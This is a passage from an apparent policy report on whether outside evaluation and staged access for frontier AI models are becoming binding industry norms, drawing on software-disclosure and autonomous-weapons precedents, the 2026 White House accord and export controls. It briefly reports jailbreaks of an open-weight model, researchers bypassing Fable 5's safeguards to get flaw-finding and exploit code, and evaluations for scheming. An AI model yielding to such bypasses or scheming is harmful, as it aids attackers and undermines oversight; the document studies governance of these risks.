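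Some software makers resented the policy. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* reports that on 11 January 2015 Google, for the second time, published a flaw that Microsoft had not yet patched. Less than two weeks later it did the same to Apple. According to SecurityWeek, Google answered the charge of unfairness partly by promising to treat all software makers strictly equally. It said that it expected others to hold it to the same standard and that flaws in Chrome and Android were subject to the same deadline.

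Software makers largely met the deadline. SecurityWeek reported that they had fixed 85% of Project Zero's first 154 flaws within 90 days, including all 37 in Adobe's Flash Player. By the time Google revised the policy for 2020, the figure had risen to 97.7%, according to Security Magazine's *Google Announces Project Zero's Full 90 Day Disclosure Policy*. These figures come from Google and cover only flaws that its own team reported. Makers may also have become faster at patching for other reasons. Still, one would expect near-universal compliance once makers had started to plan around the deadline.

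Project Zero kept its 90-day disclosure period while changing the rules around it. From January 2020, it waited the full 90 days by default before disclosing a flaw, even when a fix came early. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* reports that Project Zero later tried waiting another 30 days before publishing technical details, to give users time to install the fix.

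This case meets several conditions from the checklist for custom. The rule was public and definite, those who disliked it had time to object, and the company that promoted it accepted its burden. Acceptance is the element most in doubt. A maker that releases a fix on day 89 may believe that it owes its users a prompt repair, or it may only fear what Google will publish on day 90.

The comparison with AI is weakest when it comes to that threat to publish. Project Zero can examine software that anyone can obtain, and it needs no permission to publish. An outside evaluator needs access from the developer to test a frontier model before release, and a developer that dislikes the findings can choose another evaluator next time. The 90-day deadline shows that a private rule can spread when someone independent can enforce it. A precaution that depends on the cooperation of the company under examination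 is less likely to spread this way.

### Weapons with autonomous functions

*Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) examines a case in which hardly anyone announced a rule. It distinguishes fundamental norms, which express what is legally or morally right, from procedural norms, which express what works in a particular organisation. An army may value a weapon because it is fast and protects the army's soldiers. If many armies use the weapon routinely, that judgement about efficiency can change the public understanding of how states may use force.

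Bode and Huelss give American drone strikes as an example. They argue that the strikes fell far short of the requirements for customary law, because state practice was not dense enough and there was no opinio juris. Yet the strikes created a status quo that made further use of drones harder to challenge. Bode and Huelss conclude that researchers who look only for custom will miss standards that arise outside treaty negotiations and public debate.

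The most detailed evidence concerns air defence systems, which detect and shoot down aircraft and missiles. At least 89 militaries have them. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues automated and autonomous features in 28 such systems and examines failures involving four systems. The failures include the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner over Iran in 2020, as well as cases in which American Patriot missiles hit friendly aircraft.

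Bode and Watts found that operators had moved from actively controlling the weapon to supervising it. An operator may have almost nothing to do for hours and then have only seconds to judge whether the machine has identified its target correctly, often without understanding how it reached its answer. A person still authorises the shot, but may have little basis for refusing. After the failures, militaries made some tactical changes but did not fundamentally reconsider whether to keep adding autonomous functions. Bode and Watts read this as tacit acceptance of a reduced human role. Bode and Huelss (2022) call the process "silent norm-making" in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*.

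*Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode 2025) extends the analysis to two newer technologies. One is the loitering munition, an expendable drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. The anti-personnel models in the sample could stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours, so the operator often does not know at launch exactly what the drone will strike. Most manufacturers say that a human remains in control, but many of their products seem able to attack without one. The Turkish company STM, for example, had advertised autonomous and manual modes for its Kargu-2. After a UN panel reported in 2021 that the drone had attacked militias in Libya autonomously, STM said that the drone's missions were carried out fully by an operator.

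The other technology is decision-support software, which suggests targets or courses of action to military staff. People still make the final decisions, but they may trust the software too readily and have less time to think. Bode concludes that across all three technologies, states have come to treat a reduced form of human control as appropriate. No government planned this change, which built up over decades from many separate decisions about design and use.

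The method has limits. The European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* explains that Bode cannot observe military exercises directly, especially in Russia and China, and relies on public documents and informal conversations. Major failures also leave more documents than routine operations, so studying them may make human control look worse than it usually is. Above all, the researchers infer acceptance largely from states' continued use of the weapons. The Commission forbids this inference for custom, with good reason, since a navy facing low-flying missiles may use an automatic gun because it sees no alternative.

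States' reactions also provide some evidence. Governments have debated autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. The Asser Institute's *DILEMA Lecture by Dr Ingvild Bode* summarises her finding that the debate mostly ignored the emerging norm and sometimes endorsed it, and so validated it without examining its content. This is stronger evidence than use alone because the governments could have objected, though some may not have noticed what they were accepting.

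If Bode and Huelss are right, the structural claim needs a qualification. A practice must be visible and openly accepted to become law, but it can shape expectations without being either. Bode (2023) notes in *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices* that states carry out some of the relevant practices out of public view. Engineers and officers can come to regard a weak form of control as normal before the public knows about it. The same could happen inside AI companies, where staff might come to regard a shortened test as adequate. Outsiders could not yet cite that test as a standard, but it might be well entrenched by the time they learned of it.

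### Custom or convention?

A simpler theory might explain company practices without appealing to a sense of obligation. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis described a convention as a regularity that people follow because others do and because they prefer to match. Drivers in France keep right because everyone else does. They would be equally content to keep left if everyone else switched, but a driver who switched alone would be in danger.

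This fits some AI practices well. If developers arrange their system cards the same way, readers can compare them easily, and no developer gains much from an unusual layout. It also partly explains the 90-day deadline. Eighty or a hundred days might have worked about as well, but once software makers had built their schedules around 90, there was good reason to keep it.

A convention cannot sustain a precaution when a developer gains by being the only one to skip it. Suppose that two developers must each decide whether to spend three weeks on outside tests. If both do, each gains 3 units from public trust, and if neither does, each gains 1. If only one skips the tests, it reaches customers first and gains 4, while its rival gains nothing. Each developer then does better by skipping the tests whatever the other does, although both would gain more if both tested than if neither did. This is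 a prisoner's dilemma, the structure that Wildeford sees in competition over AI safety.

The two models lead to different predictions about what happens when a leading developer abandons a practice. If the practice is a convention, other developers will drop it too once enough of them have done so, and nobody will feel wronged. If it resembles custom, the developer will offer an excuse, others will criticise it, and at least some competitors will keep the practice despite the burden. If a precaution disappears without excuse or complaint, it was probably only a habit.

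The models also differ on omissions. A developer that saves three weeks by skipping outside tests benefits whatever its rivals do, so it needs neither a convention nor a custom to keep skipping them. Under the custom model, though, once customers and governments accept the omission as the developer's right, a critic who objects to a release without outside tests will have to explain why this developer should do more than the rest.

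## Is release without outside evaluation becoming accepted?

The leading American developers usually let outsiders test a flagship model before releasing it. Most other developers publish no evidence of such tests, so release without outside evaluation seems to be common in the rest of the industry. It is harder to tell whether anyone accepts this as a developer's right, because that depends on how customers and governments react when a developer skips the tests.

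### Who tests, and when

OpenAI has brought in outsiders to help assess its models since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. Some run their own evaluations in areas such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend). Subject experts try the model on tasks from their field. OpenAI also asks outsiders to review how its staff measure and interpret risk. Such a review can find mistakes, but it is a poor substitute for testing the model because the reviewer may never use it.

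The timing of a test matters because a developer can still delay or change a model that it has not released. After release, a developer can add safeguards to a model that runs on its own servers, but it can do little about an open-weight model, which anyone can download. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated one such model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, when the findings could still warn users but nobody could recall the downloaded copies. The model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models. It appeared to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safeguards, better than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI noted that people who run the model on their own computers can circumvent its safeguards.

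CAISI did not need Z.ai's permission because the model was available to download, but even a government body normally needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. A private evaluator may also depend on the developer for income, while a government evaluator has other duties. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the British body's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are, and the institute has been building its testing team since November 2023. Governments can also use classified knowledge that private testers lack, such as knowledge about nuclear weapons.

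*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier developers increasingly rely on outside evaluation before deployment, but that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes more broadly that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supplies. A count of the models outsiders have tested will therefore overstate how much anyone has learned about them.

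### Safety results from Chinese developers

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, reported on 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The researchers looked for published results of safety tests that they could match to a specific model. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main figures:

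- 31 releases, or 3.6%, had a published result that matched the model.
- Nine of those 31 had the result at or before launch, which is 1.1% of all releases.
- 813 releases, or 95%, had no safety disclosure at all.

That leaves 13 releases, which presumably came with some safety information but no result that the researchers could match to the model.

The study shows that these companies do not routinely publish safety results at launch. It does not show that they released 813 untested models, because a company can test a model and keep the results private. SemiAnalysis also did not measure outside evaluation itself, since published results may come from a company's own staff and outsiders' results may never be published.

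There is some outside testing in China. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a safety benchmark that CAICT, a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government, has run since April 2024. CAICT works with an industry alliance to recruit companies. A company could have submitted a model to CAICT without publishing anything that SemiAnalysis would count.

The period covered includes 2021, when no developer had a safety framework and the British institute did not exist. The nine companies also released about 95 models each, so many were probably small models or minor variants that raised few safety questions. The share among their most capable recent models could be much higher or just as low.

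### A worked example of counting

In the earlier example, a hospital sues the developer of an untested model. To show that outside evaluation before release is general practice, the hospital's lawyers would have to choose what to count, and that choice would largely determine the result.

In a small sample of five flagship models that American companies released in 2025, three had a reported outside evaluation at launch. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each reported that outsiders had tested their models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro) before release. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published no system card with Grok 4, and Meta named no comparable outside tests when it released Llama 4.

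According to SemiAnalysis's figures, only nine releases from the nine Chinese companies had a published safety result of any kind by launch, so at most nine had a published outside evaluation by then. The table combines the two sets of figures.

| What the lawyers count | Total | With a reported outside evaluation at launch | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All releases in both samples | 862 | 3 to 12 | 0.3% to 1.4% |
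| All developers, by their usual practice | 14 | 3 | 21% |
| The five American developers | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 3 | 3 | 100% |

The second row is based on the assumption that none of the nine Chinese companies usually publishes an outside evaluation at launch. This is very likely true, because together they published so few results.

The samples differ because the American one contains only flagship models, but this hardly affects the first row. Even if American developers had released another hundred models and outsiders had tested every one, the share would still be below 12%. The third row depends more on which models are included. Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, at first without a system card, which led to protests. If that model represented Google in the sample, the share would fall from 60% to 40%.

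The International Law Commission focuses on states that have had occasion to apply a rule, which gives some guidance on which row to use. A company that releases a small translation model has little occasion to test whether the model can help someone make a weapon, so counting every release makes outside evaluation look rarer than it is among the releases where it matters.

The last row has the opposite fault if the lawyers choose the three companies for their good behaviour. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found a substantial gap between these three developers and the next tier (xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud), which had major gaps in what they disclosed about risk assessment, although some had recently taken steps to improve. Because the index rates companies on safety, it would be circular to use it to decide which developers count and then find that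 those developers all take precautions.

It would be better to choose which developers to count by what their models can do. That would include xAI and Meta, along with Chinese companies whose models come close to the same capability thresholds. Outside evaluation is then an established practice at three important companies, but not a general practice at the frontier.

The developer could not use this result to claim that the industry accepts release without outside evaluation. As in the *Lotus* case, the rarity of a practice proves little by itself, and the developer would need evidence that others believe it has a right to skip the tests.

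Developers' explanations for their exceptions are more useful. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, it said the model was not a frontier model. This implied that a frontier model would have needed a system card, though the explanation did not address outside testing.

### What developers do with the findings

If developers accepted outside evaluation as a check on them, they would presumably respond to what evaluators find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, tests whether they do. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model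 or developer that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks.

For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met the paper's criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. To count as a response, a company had to describe a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attribute it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

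The 86% figure probably overstates how often developers ignore adverse findings. The definition is strict, so a company that reads a report, retrains its model and says nothing counts as having made no documented response. A problem that an evaluator finds and the developer fixes before release may never appear as an adverse finding. The sample also includes academic work that developers did not commission, and they may feel less obliged to respond to it.

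Few developers responded publicly to outside evaluators or named the report that prompted a fix. This suggests that few feel answerable to outsiders, since a developer that believed others were entitled to an answer would have reason to give one in public, and naming the report would take little effort. AI evaluators seldom have the leverage over developers that Project Zero's disclosure deadline gave it over software makers. Casper and his co-authors compare evaluation organisations with oversight bodies in fields such as food, drugs and finance, and recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up.

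### From testing agreements to a standards body

Governments have asked for outside testing since 2023. In July of that year seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would have their systems tested internally and externally before release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. The executive order of June 2026 extended this approach with a voluntary framework for early government access.

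The industry's own language has been more guarded. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a body that leading developers founded to share safety practices, published a report describing how its members carry out outside assessments "where appropriate". These can complement internal teams' assessments of a model's capabilities and safeguards. Under the report's wording, the developer decides when an outside assessment is appropriate, so a developer that skips one has not departed from the practice described. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) goes a little further, recommending ways to design valid evaluations in the hope that they will "help inform emerging standards".

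*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September 2026 leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from an essay that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July. He proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers.

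The body that oversees brokers can fine or expel its members, and federal law requires most firms that deal in securities with the public to belong to it. The proposed standards body for AI would also need mandatory membership, because if developers could leave at will, it would have much less power over a company whose model failed a test.

Other proposals would put evaluators inside the companies. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for evaluators to have "employee-like access" so that they could check whether a company keeps its commitments. Musk suggested that rivals test one another's models before release, and wanted three or four leading Chinese companies to take part. Rivals would have the skill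 to find faults and strong reason to look for them, but they would also have reason to delay a competitor's launch.

A developer shows more clearly that it accepts outside evaluation as a duty by supporting a compulsory rule than by promising to test its own models, because it concedes that outsiders should be able to hold it to the precaution. But a company that already paid for outside tests would also want such a rule if its competitors did not, and supporting a bill commits it to nothing until the bill passes. The proposals also imply that no such duty exists yet, much as the yearly UN resolutions calling for a nuclear ban implied that there was no ban.

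Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She said these include measurement standards, ways of telling outsiders about a failed test, and a duty to fix what the testers find. She warned that evaluation could become a "checkbox exercise" without them. The Belfer study, published two months later, suggests that her concern was reasonable.

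### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a short document with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. It is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred term for AI. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch at which the others agreed to it, but neither company signed.

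Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
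2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

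The third layer has outsiders assess a company's controls, but it does not require anyone to test a particular model before release. Suppose a developer hires an audit firm in December to check whether staff receive an alert when a model tries to enter another company's network, and the firm reports in June that the alerts work. The developer has met its commitment, even if it has released two models in the meantime that no outsider examined for dangerous capabilities.

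The accord also does not settle who may carry out the audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define an auditor's qualifications, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then approve them. It could also agree to leave the most serious risks out of its assessment, and customers might mistake a narrow report for a general endorsement. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. The accord does omit these rules, although Desai runs a company that sells this kind of assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who may provide it.

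The auditor reports to the board, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings. Customers and other outsiders might learn only that an audit took place.

The accord makes it harder for a signatory to go without any outside scrutiny. Because of these gaps, it may also make it easier to release a model without an outside test, since the company can reply that it has an external auditor, which is what the president and its main competitors agreed to.

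### Obligation or convenience?

Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "morally binding", which fits opinio juris better than "voluntary", the usual term for such promises. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quotes him as stressing that "I signed it as president". By signing, he put on record that his government expects this precaution.

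The companies' own commitment also carries some weight. Mascellino reports that the text allows for later laws or regulations, but that the signatories committed to the measures whether or not these are passed. A company that wanted to keep its freedom could have promised to act only if Congress did.

Other signs point towards convenience. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement and has no penalties, and the September text had no timetable. One of the companies it was meant to restrain supplied the draft. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the message to the industry as "police yourselves". Trump himself doubted that outsiders could do much. Duball records him telling reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". If the accord's sponsor thinks so, he is unlikely to object to a superficial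 audit.

Two signatories, Zuckerberg and Amodei, each called the accord a start, and Amodei sees it as a step toward stricter rules. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, sees it as a replacement for them. He announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu reads as a claim that the job was done.

The government's tone hardened in October, when its new AI task force began work. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The warning was worded as if developers had a duty, but it concerned incidents, not audits.

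On 3 December the task force met the signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and agreed on deadlines for each layer. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" and announce how it will put technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

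The companies say only that they "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. A company that misses that date can say that it tried, whereas one that has not hired an auditor by 31 December has broken its commitment. The softer wording for the meeting suggests that the drafters did not regard all the commitments as empty.

The description of the auditor's work has also changed, from assessing whether controls work to monitoring "model safety". Read literally, the new phrase would bring auditors closer to testing models, though it may only be loose drafting. Developers still don't have to wait for the auditor before releasing a model. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline.

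The dates make the commitment easier to check, since it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise with no deadline. If a signatory has no auditor on 1 January and makes an excuse, or if the White House or a competitor complains, that would be evidence that the commitment is seen as an obligation. But the published commitments do not require companies to name their auditors, so a company could miss the deadline without anyone outside knowing.

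## Is staged access now expected for the most capable models?

A developer that waits for an outside evaluation delays its release to everyone. Staged access is less of a burden, because selected customers can use the model while the rest wait. OpenAI first used staged access in 2019, when it withheld the larger versions of a model from the public. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic mostly withhold dangerous functions from people they have not vetted, and since June the US government has had some influence over who gets access first.

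### GPT-2, February to November 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but OpenAI published only a version with 124 million. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people could use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

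OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. MIT Technology Review notes that OpenAI began to speak of a "staged release" only in May. The best-known precedent for staged access therefore began as a refusal to release, with no schedule beyond a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months.

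OpenAI then published the model in steps:

- February: 124 million parameters
- May: 355 million, with samples of text from all four versions
- August: 774 million, with a report and a standard legal agreement for sharing models
- November: 1.5 billion, the full model

Between these steps OpenAI watched for misuse, and by November it had seen no strong evidence of any. It also let four research institutions study the larger versions. Cornell researchers found that readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the August version's 6.72, which suggested that releasing the full model would add little risk. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI released the full model anyway. Others had published larger models since August. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that later developers would have a test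 case.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 drew criticism from the start. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called it fear-mongering and a publicity stunt. Researchers outside OpenAI could not fully check its results without the model. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left open whether the decision was right but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

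Some developers followed OpenAI's example. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their text generator GROVER in stages, and that Hugging Face held back some of its models. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, reproduced GPT-2 and decided not to publish his copy after talking to other researchers. But a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Even this account, which is mostly OpenAI's own description of its influence, shows that developers were divided over whether to hold models back.

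Later attempts did not settle how a staged release should work. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the model itself. Someone leaked the model 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which found no standard length for the stages. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access, so that testers would not fear losing it if they published unflattering results. Anthropic and OpenAI did not use such a board when they restricted access to their strongest models in 2026.

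### Vetted access to Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It offered the model through *Project Glasswing*, a programme meant to give defenders of important software a head start over attackers. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* puts their number at nearly 50 and reports that Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations.

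Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic published a model card for but did not sell, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The card ran to 244 pages, and Anthropic announced no plans for a commercial release. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, independent software developer Simon Willison (2026) supported limiting access to security researchers, pointing out that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

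When Anthropic expanded the programme, it said the slowest part of the work was now checking, disclosing and patching the flaws that such models find. If so, the right length for the first stage depends more on how fast other companies can repair their software than on how long Anthropic needs for tests.

OpenAI built a similar arrangement around GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6. Claw Times, a minor news site, describes three levels of access. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards. Verified defenders get narrower safeguards that let them analyse malicious software and check patches. People responsible for securing critical infrastructure can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that also helps with penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). Hart (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ruled out releasing this version to the public and promised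 to work with the government to decide who could be trusted with it.

Anthropic divided access similarly in June, releasing Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check users' requests to Fable and block those that look like hacking, along with many that are probably harmless.

This differs from the GPT-2 release in two ways. The public got the new model on the first day, with only some of its functions withheld. Anthropic could also reverse its decision, because the model runs on computers it controls or rents, whereas OpenAI could not recall GPT-2 once people had downloaded it.

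### The US government steps in, June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three main parts:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", on the basis of classified tests of their cyber capabilities.
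2. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
3. Developers and the government together choose the partners that get early access.

The 30 days come before the release to partners rather than the public release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, observes that this puts the government ahead of everyone else. The order is also written on the assumption that a developer will give trusted partners a strong model before the public gets it, which makes staged access the normal way to release such a model, at least where cyber capabilities are concerned.

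Ten days later, the government acted before the framework existed. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had released both models three days earlier. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply but disagreed that such a narrow bypass justified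 recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic argued that applying that standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases.

The models also came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) reported that the department's letter did not mention any change to the restrictions on Fable. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government trusted its users. This order is good evidence that officials regard vetting as an alternative to safeguards.

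OpenAI had meanwhile planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the request to restrict the launch came from two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology. The government had never asked an American AI company to do this ahead of a release. On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners and, according to *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), told the government which partners were taking part.

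That wording may understate how much control officials had. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not expected restrictions as severe as a limit of around 20 partners, each needing government approval. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

### Does this amount to licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the Trump administration has created a de facto licensing system for frontier models. Like a licensing authority, he argues, the administration now decides what standard a model must meet, who may have it early and when it can go on sale, although Congress never gave it that power. Conner set out this reasoning in August in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and used the term again in October in a Lawfare article,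 *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

Conner argues that the export controls left the framework voluntary in name only. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and accepted the government's request two weeks later. The clearance on 8 July then looked much like a permit. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system but thinks that together they did. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank further to the right, had already reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

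Under section 3(c) of the order, however, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing them. An analysis in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without statutory authority, and that the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* says the clause rules out an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, but adds that the classified tests would be a sound basis for mandatory review if a later government wanted it.

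The disclaimer limits only what that section authorises. It does not affect the government's other powers, such as the export-control law that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic. It is doubtful that this law reaches so far. Another article in Lawfare argues that it is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. Anthropic complied and the government lifted the controls within three weeks, which left the question unsettled.

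The weakest part of Conner's argument is its treatment of the export controls as punishment for failing to cooperate. Anthropic had cooperated by testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others for weeks before the launch, and the directive followed a bypass that came to light afterwards. Another developer might conclude that cooperation offers little protection. It might equally conclude that releasing a strong model without clear approval is dangerous, which would be enough to support Conner's argument. One directive and one request are little evidence for either conclusion. The clearest test would be a developer refusing such a request and releasing its model anyway.

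The framework's secrecy makes the question harder to answer. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for information about it. Conner's October article lists things outsiders still don't know, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments. That last point could affect the UK AI Security Institute, which tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September.

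If Conner is right, the GPT-5.6 release is poor evidence of what developers accept, for the same reason that boundaries drawn under a treaty were poor evidence of custom in the North Sea cases. A company that limits a release because officials asked it to may feel no obligation to do so otherwise. But the episode does show what the government expects.

### Why developers hold models back

The main restricted releases of 2026 differ in who wanted the restriction and how long it lasted. The release in the last row dropped the limited first phase.

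| Release | First users | Who wanted the restriction | Wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Nearly 50 organisations | Anthropic | About 150 more invited |
| Mythos 5, 9 June | Project Glasswing partners | Anthropic | The public got Fable 5 on the same day |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June | Around 20 partners | US government | Cleared for broad launch on 8 July |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Selected cybersecurity and enterprise customers | OpenAI | Paying users due within days |
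| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Users of all the main products | Nobody, as far as is known | Immediate |

Developers usually say they stage access for safety, but doing so can also save computing capacity, attract publicity or please officials. In the *Asylum* case, political expediency explained much of the practice Colombia relied on, and Colombia's claim that the practice was a binding custom failed. A claim that developers owe the public a staged release could fail in the same way.

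Limited computing capacity explains some restrictions. OpenAI announced that a very fast version of GPT-5.6, running on Cerebras chips, would go to selected customers first while it added capacity, so this staged access had no safety purpose. Anthropic may also have been short of capacity for Fable 5. When the model returned in July, subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on it for a week, and after that they had to pay extra.

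But computing capacity cannot explain why Anthropic separates Fable from Mythos. Both run on the same underlying model, and a question about attacking a server takes no more computing power than an equally long question about tax law. Anthropic answers the tax question for anyone but answers the server question only for people it has vetted.

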